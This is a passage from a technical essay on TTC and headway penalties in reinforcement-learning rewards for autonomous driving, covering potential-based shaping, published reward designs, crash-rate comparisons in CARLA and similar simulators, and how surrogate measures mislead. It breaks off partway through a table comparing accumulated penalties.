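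The discount factor in *F* must also match the one in the return. If the designer adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the learner discounts by 0.99, each step contains an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$, which is an ordinary penalty at 1% of its full weight. *A Unified Framework* assumes a bounded potential for tasks that never end. The logarithm that Zhu and colleagues used is unbounded, so it would need a floor to serve as a potential.

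### Why a plain penalty is different

The TTC term in the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues depends only on the current TTC, as do nearly all the published terms in the previous section. Such a penalty $f(s)$ cannot be potential-based if it varies with TTC. To be potential-based, it would have to equal $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. From the same state *s*, the car can brake or carry on, which leads to different next states *s'*. Since $f(s)$ is the same either way, all these next states would need the same potential. If this holds everywhere, the potential is the same in every state the car can reach, and the penalty is constant.

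The motorway example shows the difference clearly. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. An early-braking policy brakes at 2.5 m/s² immediately and matches the lead car's speed after two seconds, at a gap of 25 m. Its TTC never drops below 6 s. A late-braking policy holds its speed for three seconds and then brakes at the same rate, which leaves a gap of 10 m.

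Let the penalty fall in a straight line from 0 at a TTC of 6 s or more to −1 at a TTC of zero:

$$f = \min\left(\frac{TTC}{6},\, 1\right) - 1$$

The plain version pays *f* at every step. The potential-based version uses the same function as its potential, $\Phi = f$, and pays $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. With steps of one second and a discount factor of 0.99, the late-braking car receives:

| Time | Gap | TTC | Plain penalty | Potential-based term |
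|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 6 s | 0 | −0.165 |
| 1 s | 25 m | 5 s | −0.167 | −0.163 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 4 s | −0.333 | −0.162 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 3 s | −0.500 | +0.253 |
| 4 s | 11.25 m | 4.5 s | −0.250 | +0.250 |
| 5 s | 10 m | not closing | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | | | −1.22 | 0 |

The early-braking car receives zero from both versions. The potential-based term gives the late-braking car a negative reward as its TTC falls, then a positive reward that offsets it as the TTC recovers. The plain penalty gives no offsetting reward.

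Suppose the true reward is 0.05 points per metre of progress and −50 for a crash, and that braking late raises the chance of a crash by one in 1,000. The late-braking car ends up 15 m further along, which is worth 0.74 points after discounting, and the extra crash risk subtracts 0.05. Under the true reward, late braking is therefore better by 0.69 points. Potential-based shaping leaves this difference unchanged at any weight. Adding the plain penalty instead makes early braking better by 0.53 points, but at half the weight late braking would be better again.

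### A larger margin has to come from the objective

A potential-based term does not change which policy is best, so it cannot make the best policy keep a larger margin than it would under the true reward alone. A plain penalty can increase the margin, but only by changing the objective, so the designer has to justify the larger margin as worth having for its own sake.

Potential-based shaping is useful when the true reward favours keeping the margin but the learner is slow to discover this. If braking late caused three extra crashes in every 100 approaches, the true reward would favour braking early. The learner would have to learn this from a rare and noisy signal, whereas the shaping term in the example responds within the first second. How much shaping helps depends on the potential. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar scored each run by its average success rate over the whole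 of training. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84. The straight-line potential, which does not account for the lava, scored 0.45, which was not clearly different from the score without shaping. TTC does not account for what either driver will do next, so it may be a similarly rough guide.

They also gave the straight-line signal as a plain bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away. The agents did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and they went round in loops like the bicycle. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, describes a related problem in which bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes. A bonus for good headway at each step, like that of Zhu and colleagues, could have this effect on a trip with a fixed destination, since a slower car collects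 it for longer.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it cannot sense. Despite the word "potential" in the title, the added term is an ordinary penalty for being within 80 mm of a pillar, and Hao says explicitly that it changes the optimal policy. Without the penalty, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillars on average. With it, the clearance was 47.9 mm and the path was about 19% longer.

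With pillars of the size used in training, the extra clearance made no significant difference to the success rate. The arm reached its goal without a collision in 94% of attempts with the penalty and 93% without it. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, the arm trained with the penalty still succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the arm trained without it succeeded in only 10%. The extra clearance was thus worth its drawbacks mainly when conditions differed from those in the training simulator.

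A designer who wants more clearance could instead raise the collision penalty, which belongs in the true reward anyway. When Hao multiplied the penalty by 25, the clearance was almost unchanged at 9.9 mm. Multiplying it by 50 gave 17.3 mm, with large differences between training runs. The result may not carry over to driving, because collisions in this simulation did not end the episode and the original penalty was tiny. Hao did not combine the larger penalty with potential-based shaping, which would be the natural experiment if the main obstacle is that the learner rarely experiences a collision.

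### Two defences of the plain penalty

One defence is that near misses matter in themselves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a passenger can be frightened when the driver brakes later than the passenger would like, because for a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. That fear is real even if the car was never in danger, so a reward that measures the quality of a trip should include it. TTC could be a reasonable stand-in for this, but a threshold chosen to separate unusual TTC readings from ordinary ones on a freeway doesn't measure fear. If TTC is used to represent fear, its threshold and weight should come from evidence about passengers, such as ratings or whether they use the service again.

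Uncertainty about the simulator is another reason to value the margin. The one-in-1,000 figure in the example would in practice come from simulated drivers, who may brake more predictably than real ones. If the true risk were one in 50, early braking would be better even without a TTC penalty. Hao's thicker pillars are a small-scale version of this problem. This uncertainty supports some margin but doesn't determine how much. The designer could also train on a wider range of lead-car behaviour, so that the crash penalty itself reflects the risk.

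The other, practical defence is that real training stops well short of the optimum, whereas the theorem compares policies by their returns. A plain penalty that slightly distorts the goal may still produce a better driver than a faithful reward from which the agent learns almost nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes roughly this view. It accepts that shaping can lower the best achievable performance, giving the example of a car that learns to follow slow traffic for ever, but considers shaping effective in practice as long as designers examine the side effects.

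The point is fair, and the early deaths in the lava task support it, since a guarantee about optimal policies covers little of what happens during learning. But it is a claim about results, so designers need to test it by measuring the trained policy against the true reward. A higher shaped return does not show that the penalty helped. If the penalty is meant only to help learning, the designer can also fade it out during training, so that the true reward alone then determines which policy is best.

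### Keeping the two rewards apart

Such a test requires the designer to say which part of the reward is the true one, and few do. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. The first is for unsafe shaping, where part of the reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring an outcome. Their rule of thumb is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them," and they say a designer who departs from it should either use a method guaranteed not to change the best policy, such as potential-based shaping, or have a persuasive argument that the shaping is harmless.

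"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" classifies 13 of the 19 papers it reviewed, with confidence, as using reward shaping, and says two more arguably did. The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, for example, or to avoid changing lanes. Of the eight papers it studied in detail from those 13, only two acknowledged that they were using shaping. None separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

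Two of the 13 papers used a reward term based on distance to other vehicles. One penalised getting close. The other, by Wang and colleagues (2020), added 0.02 points per metre of longitudinal distance and 0.1 points per metre of lateral distance to the nearest vehicle at each step of a planned path. When no vehicle was within 20 m, the formula used fixed distances of 20 m and 3.5 m, which gave 0.75 points per step. About 67 such steps add up to 50 points, the size of the penalty for a collision.

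Potential-based shaping would not have fixed most of these rewards, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even when the true reward is flawed. Another of the checks compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to drive for each reward to score driving above staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving could score higher with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this hardly matters.

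The true reward in the motorway example fails in the same way, because the penalty for a crash only equals the reward for a kilometre of progress. With a crash penalty above about 735 points, early braking would score higher even without a TTC term. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty can teach a policy that drives badly not to move at all. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

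Knox and colleagues mainly advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return from each. Separating them also makes clear that a designer may adjust the shaping reward until the car learns well, because shaping is part of the solution, whereas adjusting the true reward for that purpose changes the problem. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

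The distinction between a true reward and a shaping reward matters most when the safety term is large. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 200 points for every step with a TTC below the threshold, the same penalty as for a collision. If the term is a true reward, one step of low TTC is as bad as a crash, which few people would accept. If it is meant only as shaping, nothing guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

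### Few driving policies use the safe form

No published driving policy appears to use TTC as the potential in potential-based shaping. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*. They trained small race cars on tasks that included following a leading car. Their potential includes a score for keeping a comfortable distance, which stops counting as soon as the car violates a safety requirement. But the formula does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. By Grześ's analysis, the total therefore depends on how the episode ends, so a run that ends in a collision loses extra points.

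*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) applies potential-based shaping to full-size traffic, but its potential depends on reaching a desired speed and lane. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential based on distance, a constant divided by the gap to the nearest hostile vehicle. But this potential helps train a predictor of crash risk, which the system uses to create dangerous test scenarios for automated cars, and is not part of the driving policy's reward. One likely reason distance-based potentials are scarce in driving rewards is that most designers who add a TTC term want the larger gap itself, which potential-based shaping cannot give them.

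## Do policies trained with these terms crash less?

In the clearest comparison so far, adding a risk term to an otherwise unchanged reward cut collisions at simulated intersections from about 51% of test drives to about 30%. Few researchers have run such a test, which requires two policies that differ only in the safety term, the same traffic for both, and a count of crashes instead of low TTC readings. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which lists reward terms for the CARLA driving simulator, cites only two papers for TTC penalties.

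### A risk term at intersections

The comparison comes from the 2025 paper by Abouelazm and colleagues that used the blocked road to argue for a dense safety term. Their reward ranks the objectives of driving and gives the lower ranks less weight:

| Rank | Objective | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the drive ends | +50 at the goal (+25 if off-centre in the lane), −50 for leaving the road, −25 to −50 for a collision, depending on speed |
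| 2 | Traffic rules | −1 per step while breaking a rule |
| 3 | Progress and risk | up to +1 per step for progress, down to −1 for risk |
| 4 | Driving style: speed near 4 m/s, close to the lane centre | penalty with weight 0.25 |
| 5 | Comfort | penalty with weight 0.0625 |

Progress and risk have the same rank, so the maximum risk penalty exactly cancels the reward for a step at top speed. Running out of time carries no penalty, because a careful driver sometimes has to wait.

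For most encounters, the risk penalty depends on how much room the ego vehicle has in each direction:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{\left(1 + (g_x/r_x)^{m} + (g_y/r_y)^{n}\right)^4}$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two vehicles. Each is the distance between their centres in that direction minus half their combined length or width. The ego vehicle should keep clearances of $r_x$ and $r_y$, and the exponents *m* and *n* set how sharply the penalty falls in each direction. The penalty is 1 when both gaps are zero and shrinks towards zero as they grow.

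The printed formula gives almost no penalty when one car is directly behind another, even if their bumpers touch. The cars overlap sideways, so the second fraction is negative, and raising it to an even power gives a large positive number, which makes the penalty tiny. Presumably the software counts an overlap as zero space.

Abouelazm and colleagues calculate two penalties and give each half the weight. The geometric penalty uses fixed clearances of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The dynamic penalty depends on how the two road users are moving, and the paper distinguishes four cases:

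- **Same direction.** The lengthwise clearance is the RSS safe distance, with a response time of 0.3 s. If both cars travel at 5 m/s, it is 6 m. The exponents are 4 lengthwise and 2 sideways, which gives a penalty of 0.78 at a gap of 3 m, 0.06 at 6 m and practically nothing at 12 m.
- **Opposite directions.** Both cars speed up towards each other during the response time and then brake, so the formula adds their stopping distances. At 5 m/s each, the clearance is 15 m. The exponents swap, because oncoming cars mainly need room at the side.
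- **A static obstacle.** Only the ego vehicle has to stop, which takes about 7.5 m from 5 m/s.
- **Crossing paths.** TTC replaces the ellipsoid. The software draws a circle around each vehicle, assumes that both accelerate towards each other as hard as they can, and calculates when the circles would touch. The penalty follows the logarithm of Zhu and colleagues, with the same 7 s threshold but a maximum of 1, which it reaches at 0.7 s.

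Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at each step, so many harmless encounters cannot add up to one dangerous one.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained a policy that receives camera and lidar data and chooses a target speed and a position in the lane, while a conventional planner does the steering. They trained it at seven intersections without traffic lights in one CARLA town and tested it at three others. They placed vehicles and obstacles at random, at 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum number, and varied the vehicles' shapes, speeds and lane positions. They trained three versions with different rewards but the same network, learning settings and number of steps. The first reward covers traffic rules and progress, the second adds style and comfort, and the third adds risk.

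| Outcome (% of drives) | Traffic density | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50% | 42.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| | 75% | 55.6 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| | 100% | 61.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 |
| Left the road | 50% | 23.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| | 75% | 17.7 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| | 100% | 16.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Reached the goal | 50% | 34.2 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| | 75% | 26.6 | 45.5 | 60.6 |
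| | 100% | 21.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 |

The last two columns show the effect of the risk term alone. Averaged over the three densities, the collision rate fell from 50.7% to 29.6%. The paper reports a 21% reduction, which matches the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is 42%. Average speed stayed at 3.1 m/s and the average share of the route completed rose from 61% to 71%, so the policy did not reduce collisions by driving more slowly or covering less of the route.

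However, the share of drives that ended off the road rose from 0.1% to 9.7%. Counting both collisions and off-road drives as failures, the improvement is 11 percentage points instead of 21. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. It seems more likely to be a gap in the reward, because the risk term penalises closeness to vehicles and obstacles but not to the edge of the road. The final penalties do not favour swerving off, since leaving the road loses 50 reward points and a collision at 3 m/s loses only 37.5. The simulation also stops at the road's edge, so we don't know what the car would have hit next.

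The experiment does not show which part of the risk term helped. TTC covered crossing traffic, which matters a lot at an intersection, but the fixed clearances applied there too. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that plain TTC and headway are too simple for real traffic, yet they did not train a policy on either for comparison.

### Would the advantage survive more training?

A policy that crashes in 30% of drives still drives poorly, and a reward term that helps it may not help a policy that already drives well. The paper also doesn't report how many times Abouelazm and colleagues repeated the training or how many test drives they ran. Repetition matters because the random starting point of training can greatly affect the result.

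Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained most versions five times with different random seeds and evaluated each one three times. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or other infraction. In one set of runs that all used the same reward, the score averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 14.

Jaeger and colleagues also compared a popular dense reward with a much sparser one. The dense reward compares the car's speed, position and direction at every step with the choices of a rule-based planner. The sparse reward is based on distance travelled along the route, with reductions for lesser infractions, and a collision ends the drive. When each network update used 256 samples, policies trained on the dense reward scored 34 points and those trained on the sparse reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples per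 update, the scores were 2 and 38, because the policies trained on the dense reward learned to stay put on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues then trained with the sparse reward on 300 million samples, and the score averaged 64 over three runs.

This result weakens the argument that a reward based only on crashes and progress is too sparse to learn from. It did not test TTC, though, and a TTC penalty might work better with large updates than that dense reward did. A comparison made at one training budget, like the intersection comparison, may also give a different result at another.

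### Earlier comparisons

Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result where an obstacle hides some of the traffic. Their penalty assumes the worst case and is zero if the ego vehicle can still stop before the stop line, or can clear the crossing more than 3 s before the other car could arrive. Otherwise, the penalty is one point. They trained the same type of network on this reward and on one that scores only collisions and successful crossings, apart from a tiny penalty for time.

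In CARLA, the policy trained on risk crossed successfully more often in most of the harder tests, which had denser traffic, worse occlusion, noisy speed readings or a sensor range of 40 m instead of 70 m. It crept forward where the view was poor, while the other policy drove fast and stopped suddenly. Kamran and colleagues show the success rates only in charts. They also replaced the whole reward, since the risk version rewards speed at every step and its formula has no separate collision penalty. The result therefore supports dense rewards in general, and we cannot use it to quantify the safety margin.

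TTC gets a more direct test in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This CARLA study starts from a standard reward that already penalises collisions, speeding and leaving the lane. To this it adds the 200-point penalty for low TTC described earlier, which covers traffic in front, plus 50 points for a low TTC at the side and a small penalty for abrupt steering. The researchers trained in one town and tested in three others:

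| Town | Distance without incident | Share of steps completed | Lane departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town04 | 220 m → 91 m | 16% → 49% | 31% → 0% |
| Town05 | 123 m → 50 m | 23% → 39% | 12% → 0% |
| Town06 | 144 m → 195 m | 30% → 63% | 17% → 0% |

In the first two towns the car lasted longer but covered less than half the distance, which suggests it drove much more slowly. The study reports no crash rate, and its settings list only 10 test drives per version, so the differences between towns may be partly due to chance.

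In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a risk penalty in a racing game with obstacles but no other traffic. They raised the penalty for driving at the edge of the track from 1 point to 200, but also increased the bonus for new stretches of track and allowed longer training episodes, so the penalty's own effect is unclear.

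The effect also depended on the learning algorithm. Over 1,000 test drives, the new reward reduced the number of times the car left the track from 721 to 5 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), but only from 771 to 769 with a second algorithm. The policy trained with a third, a deep Q-network, never left the track and had the best safety scores overall, because under the new reward it took no action. Wu and colleagues noticed this and called the policy invalid. They did not report how often the cars hit obstacles.

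### Scoring a policy on its own reward

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with TTC in its reward and then used TTC to judge its safety, which is circular. A policy trained with a TTC penalty would look safer on this test whether or not it crashed less. It might have learned to brake early for real hazards, or only to avoid situations that have a low TTC but rarely end in a crash.

The underlying problem is Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues cite: a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if low TTC is associated with crashes among human drivers, the association may be weaker for a policy trained for millions of steps to raise TTC.

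*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains simulated road users to endanger the car under test, so it rewards them for low TTC. When the TTC term was removed, the rate of TTC values below 3 s fell from 10.0% to 7.1%, with error margins of less than one point. The collision measure fell from 0.71 to 0.51, but its margins were more than 0.2 either way, so that change could be due to chance. Removing a separate reward for proximity had little effect on the TTC rate (9.4%) but a larger apparent effect on collisions (0.40). Judging the two terms by TTC alone would therefore have made the TTC term look more important.

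Some studies are only partly circular. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) trained a policy with penalties based on the gap and on the braking needed to avoid a collision. The policy never crashed in their tests, even when the lead car braked as hard as it could, which is evidence about crashes. Their comparison with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, is partly circular because one finding was that the policy earned more reward, which it had been trained to do.

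In their intersection tests, Abouelazm and colleagues avoided circularity by counting collisions, and Kamran and colleagues avoided it by counting successful crossings. The CARLA study with frontal and lateral TTC also avoided it by scoring all its policies on the original reward, without the TTC terms, but that score mixes collisions with speed and steering. Wu and colleagues counted departures from the track, which are real failures in that game but are close to what the new reward penalised.

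TTC can be a fair test of a policy that wasn't trained on it. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) further trains a driving model on moments when someone had to take over from it. It uses a reward based on collisions and distance, and reports average TTC as a separate check. Removing the collision part of the reward clearly lowered TTC in that system, but this doesn't show that training a policy to raise TTC would prevent collisions.

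### The same measures as a filter

A designer can also use TTC or headway to override the policy's actions. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, did this during training with a filter that began to brake when headway fell to 1.6 s or TTC to 2.5 s, and braked fully at a headway of 0.5 s or a TTC of 1 s. If the policy was already braking harder, the filter did nothing. The policy also lost 0.1 reward points whenever it crossed one of the limits.

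Each policy was then tested with the filter off in 120 motorway drives behind a simulated lead car that braked hard about once an hour. With a well-tuned network, neither policy crashed, although the one trained without the filter had crashed 30 times during training. With a small network and deliberately poor settings, the policy trained without the filter crashed in all 120 drives, while the one trained with it crashed in none.

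Both versions earned a reward for keeping a headway of 2 s, which was enough to prevent crashes with the good network but not with the poor one. Whether a surrogate term prevents crashes may therefore depend on the rest of the system. Kuutti and colleagues did not report a crash test for a policy trained with the filter but without the penalty, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

Neither of the two good networks crashed, and which one looks safer depends on the measure. Training with the filter raised the shortest headway from 1.53 s to 1.69 s, but the smallest gap shrank from 15.3 m to 13.4 m.

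At intersections, a car can decide when to go using TTC alone, by waiting until it exceeds a threshold. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared this rule with learned policies. The rule never crashed because the researchers set its threshold in each scenario to the lowest value that gave zero collisions. The best learned policy generally crossed faster and, excluding the hardest scenario, crashed 7 times in 40,000 simulations. A designer who can accept slower crossings may therefore prefer a rule or filter that stays active on the road, since a reward term influences the policy only during training.

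### From simulated crashes to real ones

A simulated crash rate depends heavily on how the other drivers behave. Jaeger and colleagues replayed recorded human drives in nuPlan, a simulator built on real traffic data. The drives had a collision score of 98.8 out of 100 when the surrounding vehicles also repeated their recorded movements, but the same drives scored 85.6 when a simple formula controlled those vehicles. A policy can also learn the habits of the simulated drivers it trained with, and crash more when it meets different ones.

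Simulated rates also can't be converted into crashes per kilometre on real roads. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy that completes 97.4% of its test scenarios, which replay real traffic. The policy usually drives for the last 8 s of each 9 s scenario, so it fails about once every five minutes of driving. These failures include leaving the road and running red lights as well as collisions, but people drive a million hours per fatal accident. Severity differs too. Cars at the intersections simulated by Abouelazm and colleagues averaged about 11 km/h, and most collisions between cars at such speeds would damage bodywork.

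A simulation can show which of two policies crashes less under the same conditions. That ranking is more likely to hold on real roads if it also holds with several traffic models and after longer training. Jaeger and colleagues leave transferring their policy to real cars for future work.

As policies get safer, it takes many more test drives to show which one crashes less. About 80 independent drives per policy are usually enough to distinguish a 51% collision rate from a 30% one. If a policy crashed once in 10,000 drives and a TTC term halved that rate, detecting the difference as reliably would take nearly half a million drives per policy. None of these comparisons reports a test of that size.

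## Which bad behaviours still earn a good score?

A policy can raise its score without driving better, because a reward covers only what its formulas measure. Some dangerous situations score perfectly on TTC or headway, and some careful manoeuvres lose more points than reckless ones. Researchers have found trained policies exploiting gaps like these. The formulas would also reward other bad behaviours, but nobody seems to have looked for them in a trained policy.

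### Dangerous states with good readings

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 5 m apart, which is a headway of 0.17 s. The gap isn't shrinking, so TTC is infinite and a TTC penalty stays at zero while they drive like this. Now the lead car brakes at 7 m/s², and the ego vehicle reacts after 1 s and brakes equally hard. During that second the gap shrinks to 1.5 m and the closing speed grows to 7 m/s. Both cars then slow down at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 7 m/s and the ego vehicle hits the lead car 0.2 s later.

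When two cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear one avoids a crash only if its driver's reaction time is no longer than its headway, so headway is a good measure of this danger. TTC starts to fall only when the lead car brakes, and the logarithmic penalty of Zhu and colleagues, with its 7 s threshold, would begin about 0.1 s later. By then, a driver with a 1 s reaction time and a shorter headway can no longer avoid the crash. The critic can still learn to link the penalty to the earlier decision to follow so closely, but only from episodes in which the lead car brakes hard. The TTC term was meant to reduce the need for such rare events in training.

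Headway fails in the opposite case because it ignores closing speed. If the ego vehicle, again at 30 m/s, is 60 m behind a stationary queue, its headway is 2 s, the gap driving instructors recommend. Stopping in 60 m requires a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², so a car that can brake at 7 m/s² will hit the queue even if it reacts instantly. If it reacts after 1 s, it hits the queue at 22 m/s (79 km/h). The headway term in the Flow benchmark starts at 1 s, when the queue is 30 m away and stopping would require 15 m/s².

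A reward with both terms catches both cases. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, the tailgating car earns almost none of the headway reward, and the car approaching the queue loses 1.25 points per step for its TTC. But the two measures together still don't show how bad a crash would be, as the second and third rows of this table illustrate:

| Situation | TTC | Headway | Braking needed (DRAC) | RSS margin |
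|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart | infinite | 0.17 s | 0 | −23 m |
| 30 m/s, stationary queue 60 m ahead | 2 s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | −33 m |
| 1 m/s, parked car 2 m ahead | 2 s | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² | +1.2 m |
| Lorry alongside, 1 m away, drifting closer at 0.5 m/s | none in lane | none in lane | none in lane | none in lane |

The RSS margins use the less cautious values from the motorway example in the first section. A car creeping towards a parked one has the same TTC and headway as a car about to hit a queue at motorway speed, although the faster car has 900 times as much kinetic energy for the same mass. RSS separates the first three cases correctly, but with the same values it also rates gaps that many drivers keep every day as too short.

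A crash penalty doesn't necessarily account for severity, which most surrogate measures leave out. Abouelazm and colleagues note in their 2024 review that a fixed penalty treats a slow bump like a fast collision with a pedestrian. One alternative they describe multiplies the penalty by the squared speed plus 0.5, so a crash at 15 m/s incurs about 150 times the penalty of one at 1 m/s. A few surrogate measures do include severity. The probabilistic driving risk field, for example, multiplies the chance of a collision by the energy it would release, given both vehicles' masses.

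In the last row of the table, the lorry will touch the ego vehicle in 2 s, but a measure that covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane is undefined for it. If the lorry moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it, TTC can go from undefined to 0.5 s in a single step. *LA-RL* (2025), a highway-driving system, therefore adds a sideways TTC and a penalty based on the distance to the nearest vehicle in any direction.

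Measuring in two dimensions also causes problems, because the software has to assume where everyone is going. On a bend, two oncoming cars that will pass each other normally may appear to be on a collision course if the software extends their current headings in straight lines. De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023) point out in *PRISMA* that a surrogate measure applies only where its assumptions about future movement are valid. Those assumptions are least likely to hold for merging traffic and pedestrians.

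### How well do the measures predict crashes?

These examples could be rare exceptions to a generally good measure. Traffic researchers test this on naturalistic driving data, which instruments record in ordinary drivers' cars over months. One of the best-known collections, the 100-Car study, covers about two million miles.

*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) tests six measures, including TTC and DRAC, on 85 rear-end conflicts from naturalistic driving, one crash and 84 near misses. It classes 28 of them as high-risk, based on how hard and how suddenly the driver braked. It then tunes each measure to flag all 28 and as few of the others as possible. Only about 35% of the events that each measure flagged were high-risk. Flagging all 85 would have given 33%, so the measures hardly distinguished serious conflicts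 from milder ones.

This is partly due to a single event, in which two cars were travelling fast and close together at almost the same speed, much like the tailgating example. To catch it, Lu and colleagues had to lower the DRAC threshold to 0.35 m/s², which is hardly braking at all, and raise the TTC threshold to 4.5 s. All six measures would probably have done better if the test had allowed each to miss one or two events. But the event also shows that situations TTC tends to miss do occur in real traffic, even in a sample of 85.

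Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, used the 100-Car data to compare crashes and near misses with calm driving. They counted a warning whenever a measure passed its threshold before the end of a sequence. When the threshold for a two-dimensional version of TTC was set to catch 80% of the dangerous sequences, 99% of its warnings were correct. When it was set to catch 90%, 65% of its warnings were correct, compared with more than 97% for two other traditional measures.

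The two results are compatible because it is easier to distinguish danger from calm driving than one near miss from another. The calm sequences had no braking harder than 1.5 m/s². This suggests that a low TTC in a reward is a reasonable sign that something is wrong, but differences among low values may mean much less. The logarithmic penalty gives those differences the most weight because it grows fastest near zero.

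TTC did much worse on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study that Li and colleagues kept for testing. They report zero precision for TTC at both 80% and 90% detection. A threshold that catches any crashes can't have zero precision, so this presumably means that no TTC threshold caught even 80% of them. At thresholds where at least 90% of warnings were correct, TTC gave 1.8 s of warning on average. A driver who takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² could slow by only about 6 m/s in that time.

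*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, similarly describes a TTC between 1 and 2.5 s as ambiguous, because a great many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. The correlation between conflict counts and crash counts also changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design. The paper considers surrogate measures reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Given the 85 conflicts, its view of severity ranking seems generous. The unreliability for absolute risk matters when setting a reward weight, because the weight implies how much crash risk a low TTC represents, and that isn't known.

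TTC predictions also get worse further ahead. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at traffic lights, cites a 2024 finding that TTC performs worse beyond a horizon of about two seconds. A penalty with a threshold of 4 s or 7 s starts well beyond that horizon and mostly applies to situations that the drivers will resolve themselves. It can still usefully encourage early braking, but it is then more a preference for gentle approaches than an estimate of crash risk.

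Better measures exist. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, trained a model on ordinary driving, without crash data, to learn which spacing is normal in a given situation. Unusually tight spacing counts as risky. In the SHRP2 test by Li and colleagues, 94% of this model's warnings were correct when it caught 90% of crashes. Li and colleagues' own model, trained on pairs of moments to tell which one was more dangerous, had nearly the same precision and gave 6.0 s of warning on average.

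Neither paper trains a driving policy on its measure, which would be a harder test. Li and colleagues object that unusual spacing may be harmless and common spacing dangerous. On the Dutch motorway described earlier, where cars kept an average headway of less than a second, a model of normal driving could learn to rate tailgating as safe. A policy rewarded by a neural network would also have millions of chances to find situations the network wrongly rates as safe.

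### What happens when the penalties add up

Even an accurate measure can create bad incentives when the software sums it over time. Two manoeuvres scored with the logarithmic penalty, $\ln(TTC/7)$, at ten steps per second illustrate this.

In the first, the ego vehicle approaches a slower car from 50 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s and slows so that TTC stays at 5 s. After 5 s the gap is 18 m and the closing speed is 3.7 m/s. The ego vehicle never brakes harder than 2 m/s². Most passengers would call this good driving, but it loses 0.34 points per step for 50 steps, or 16.8 in total.

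In the second, the ego vehicle darts across a lane and its TTC is 0.5 s for 0.3 s, for example when it is 5 m from a car and closing at 10 m/s. It loses 2.64 points per step for only three steps, a total of 7.9. This manoeuvre is nearly eight times worse than the first at its most dangerous moment, but it loses less than half as many points.

| Penalty, at 10 steps per second | 5 s at a TTC of 5 s | 0.3 s at a TTC of 0.5 s |
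|---|---|---|
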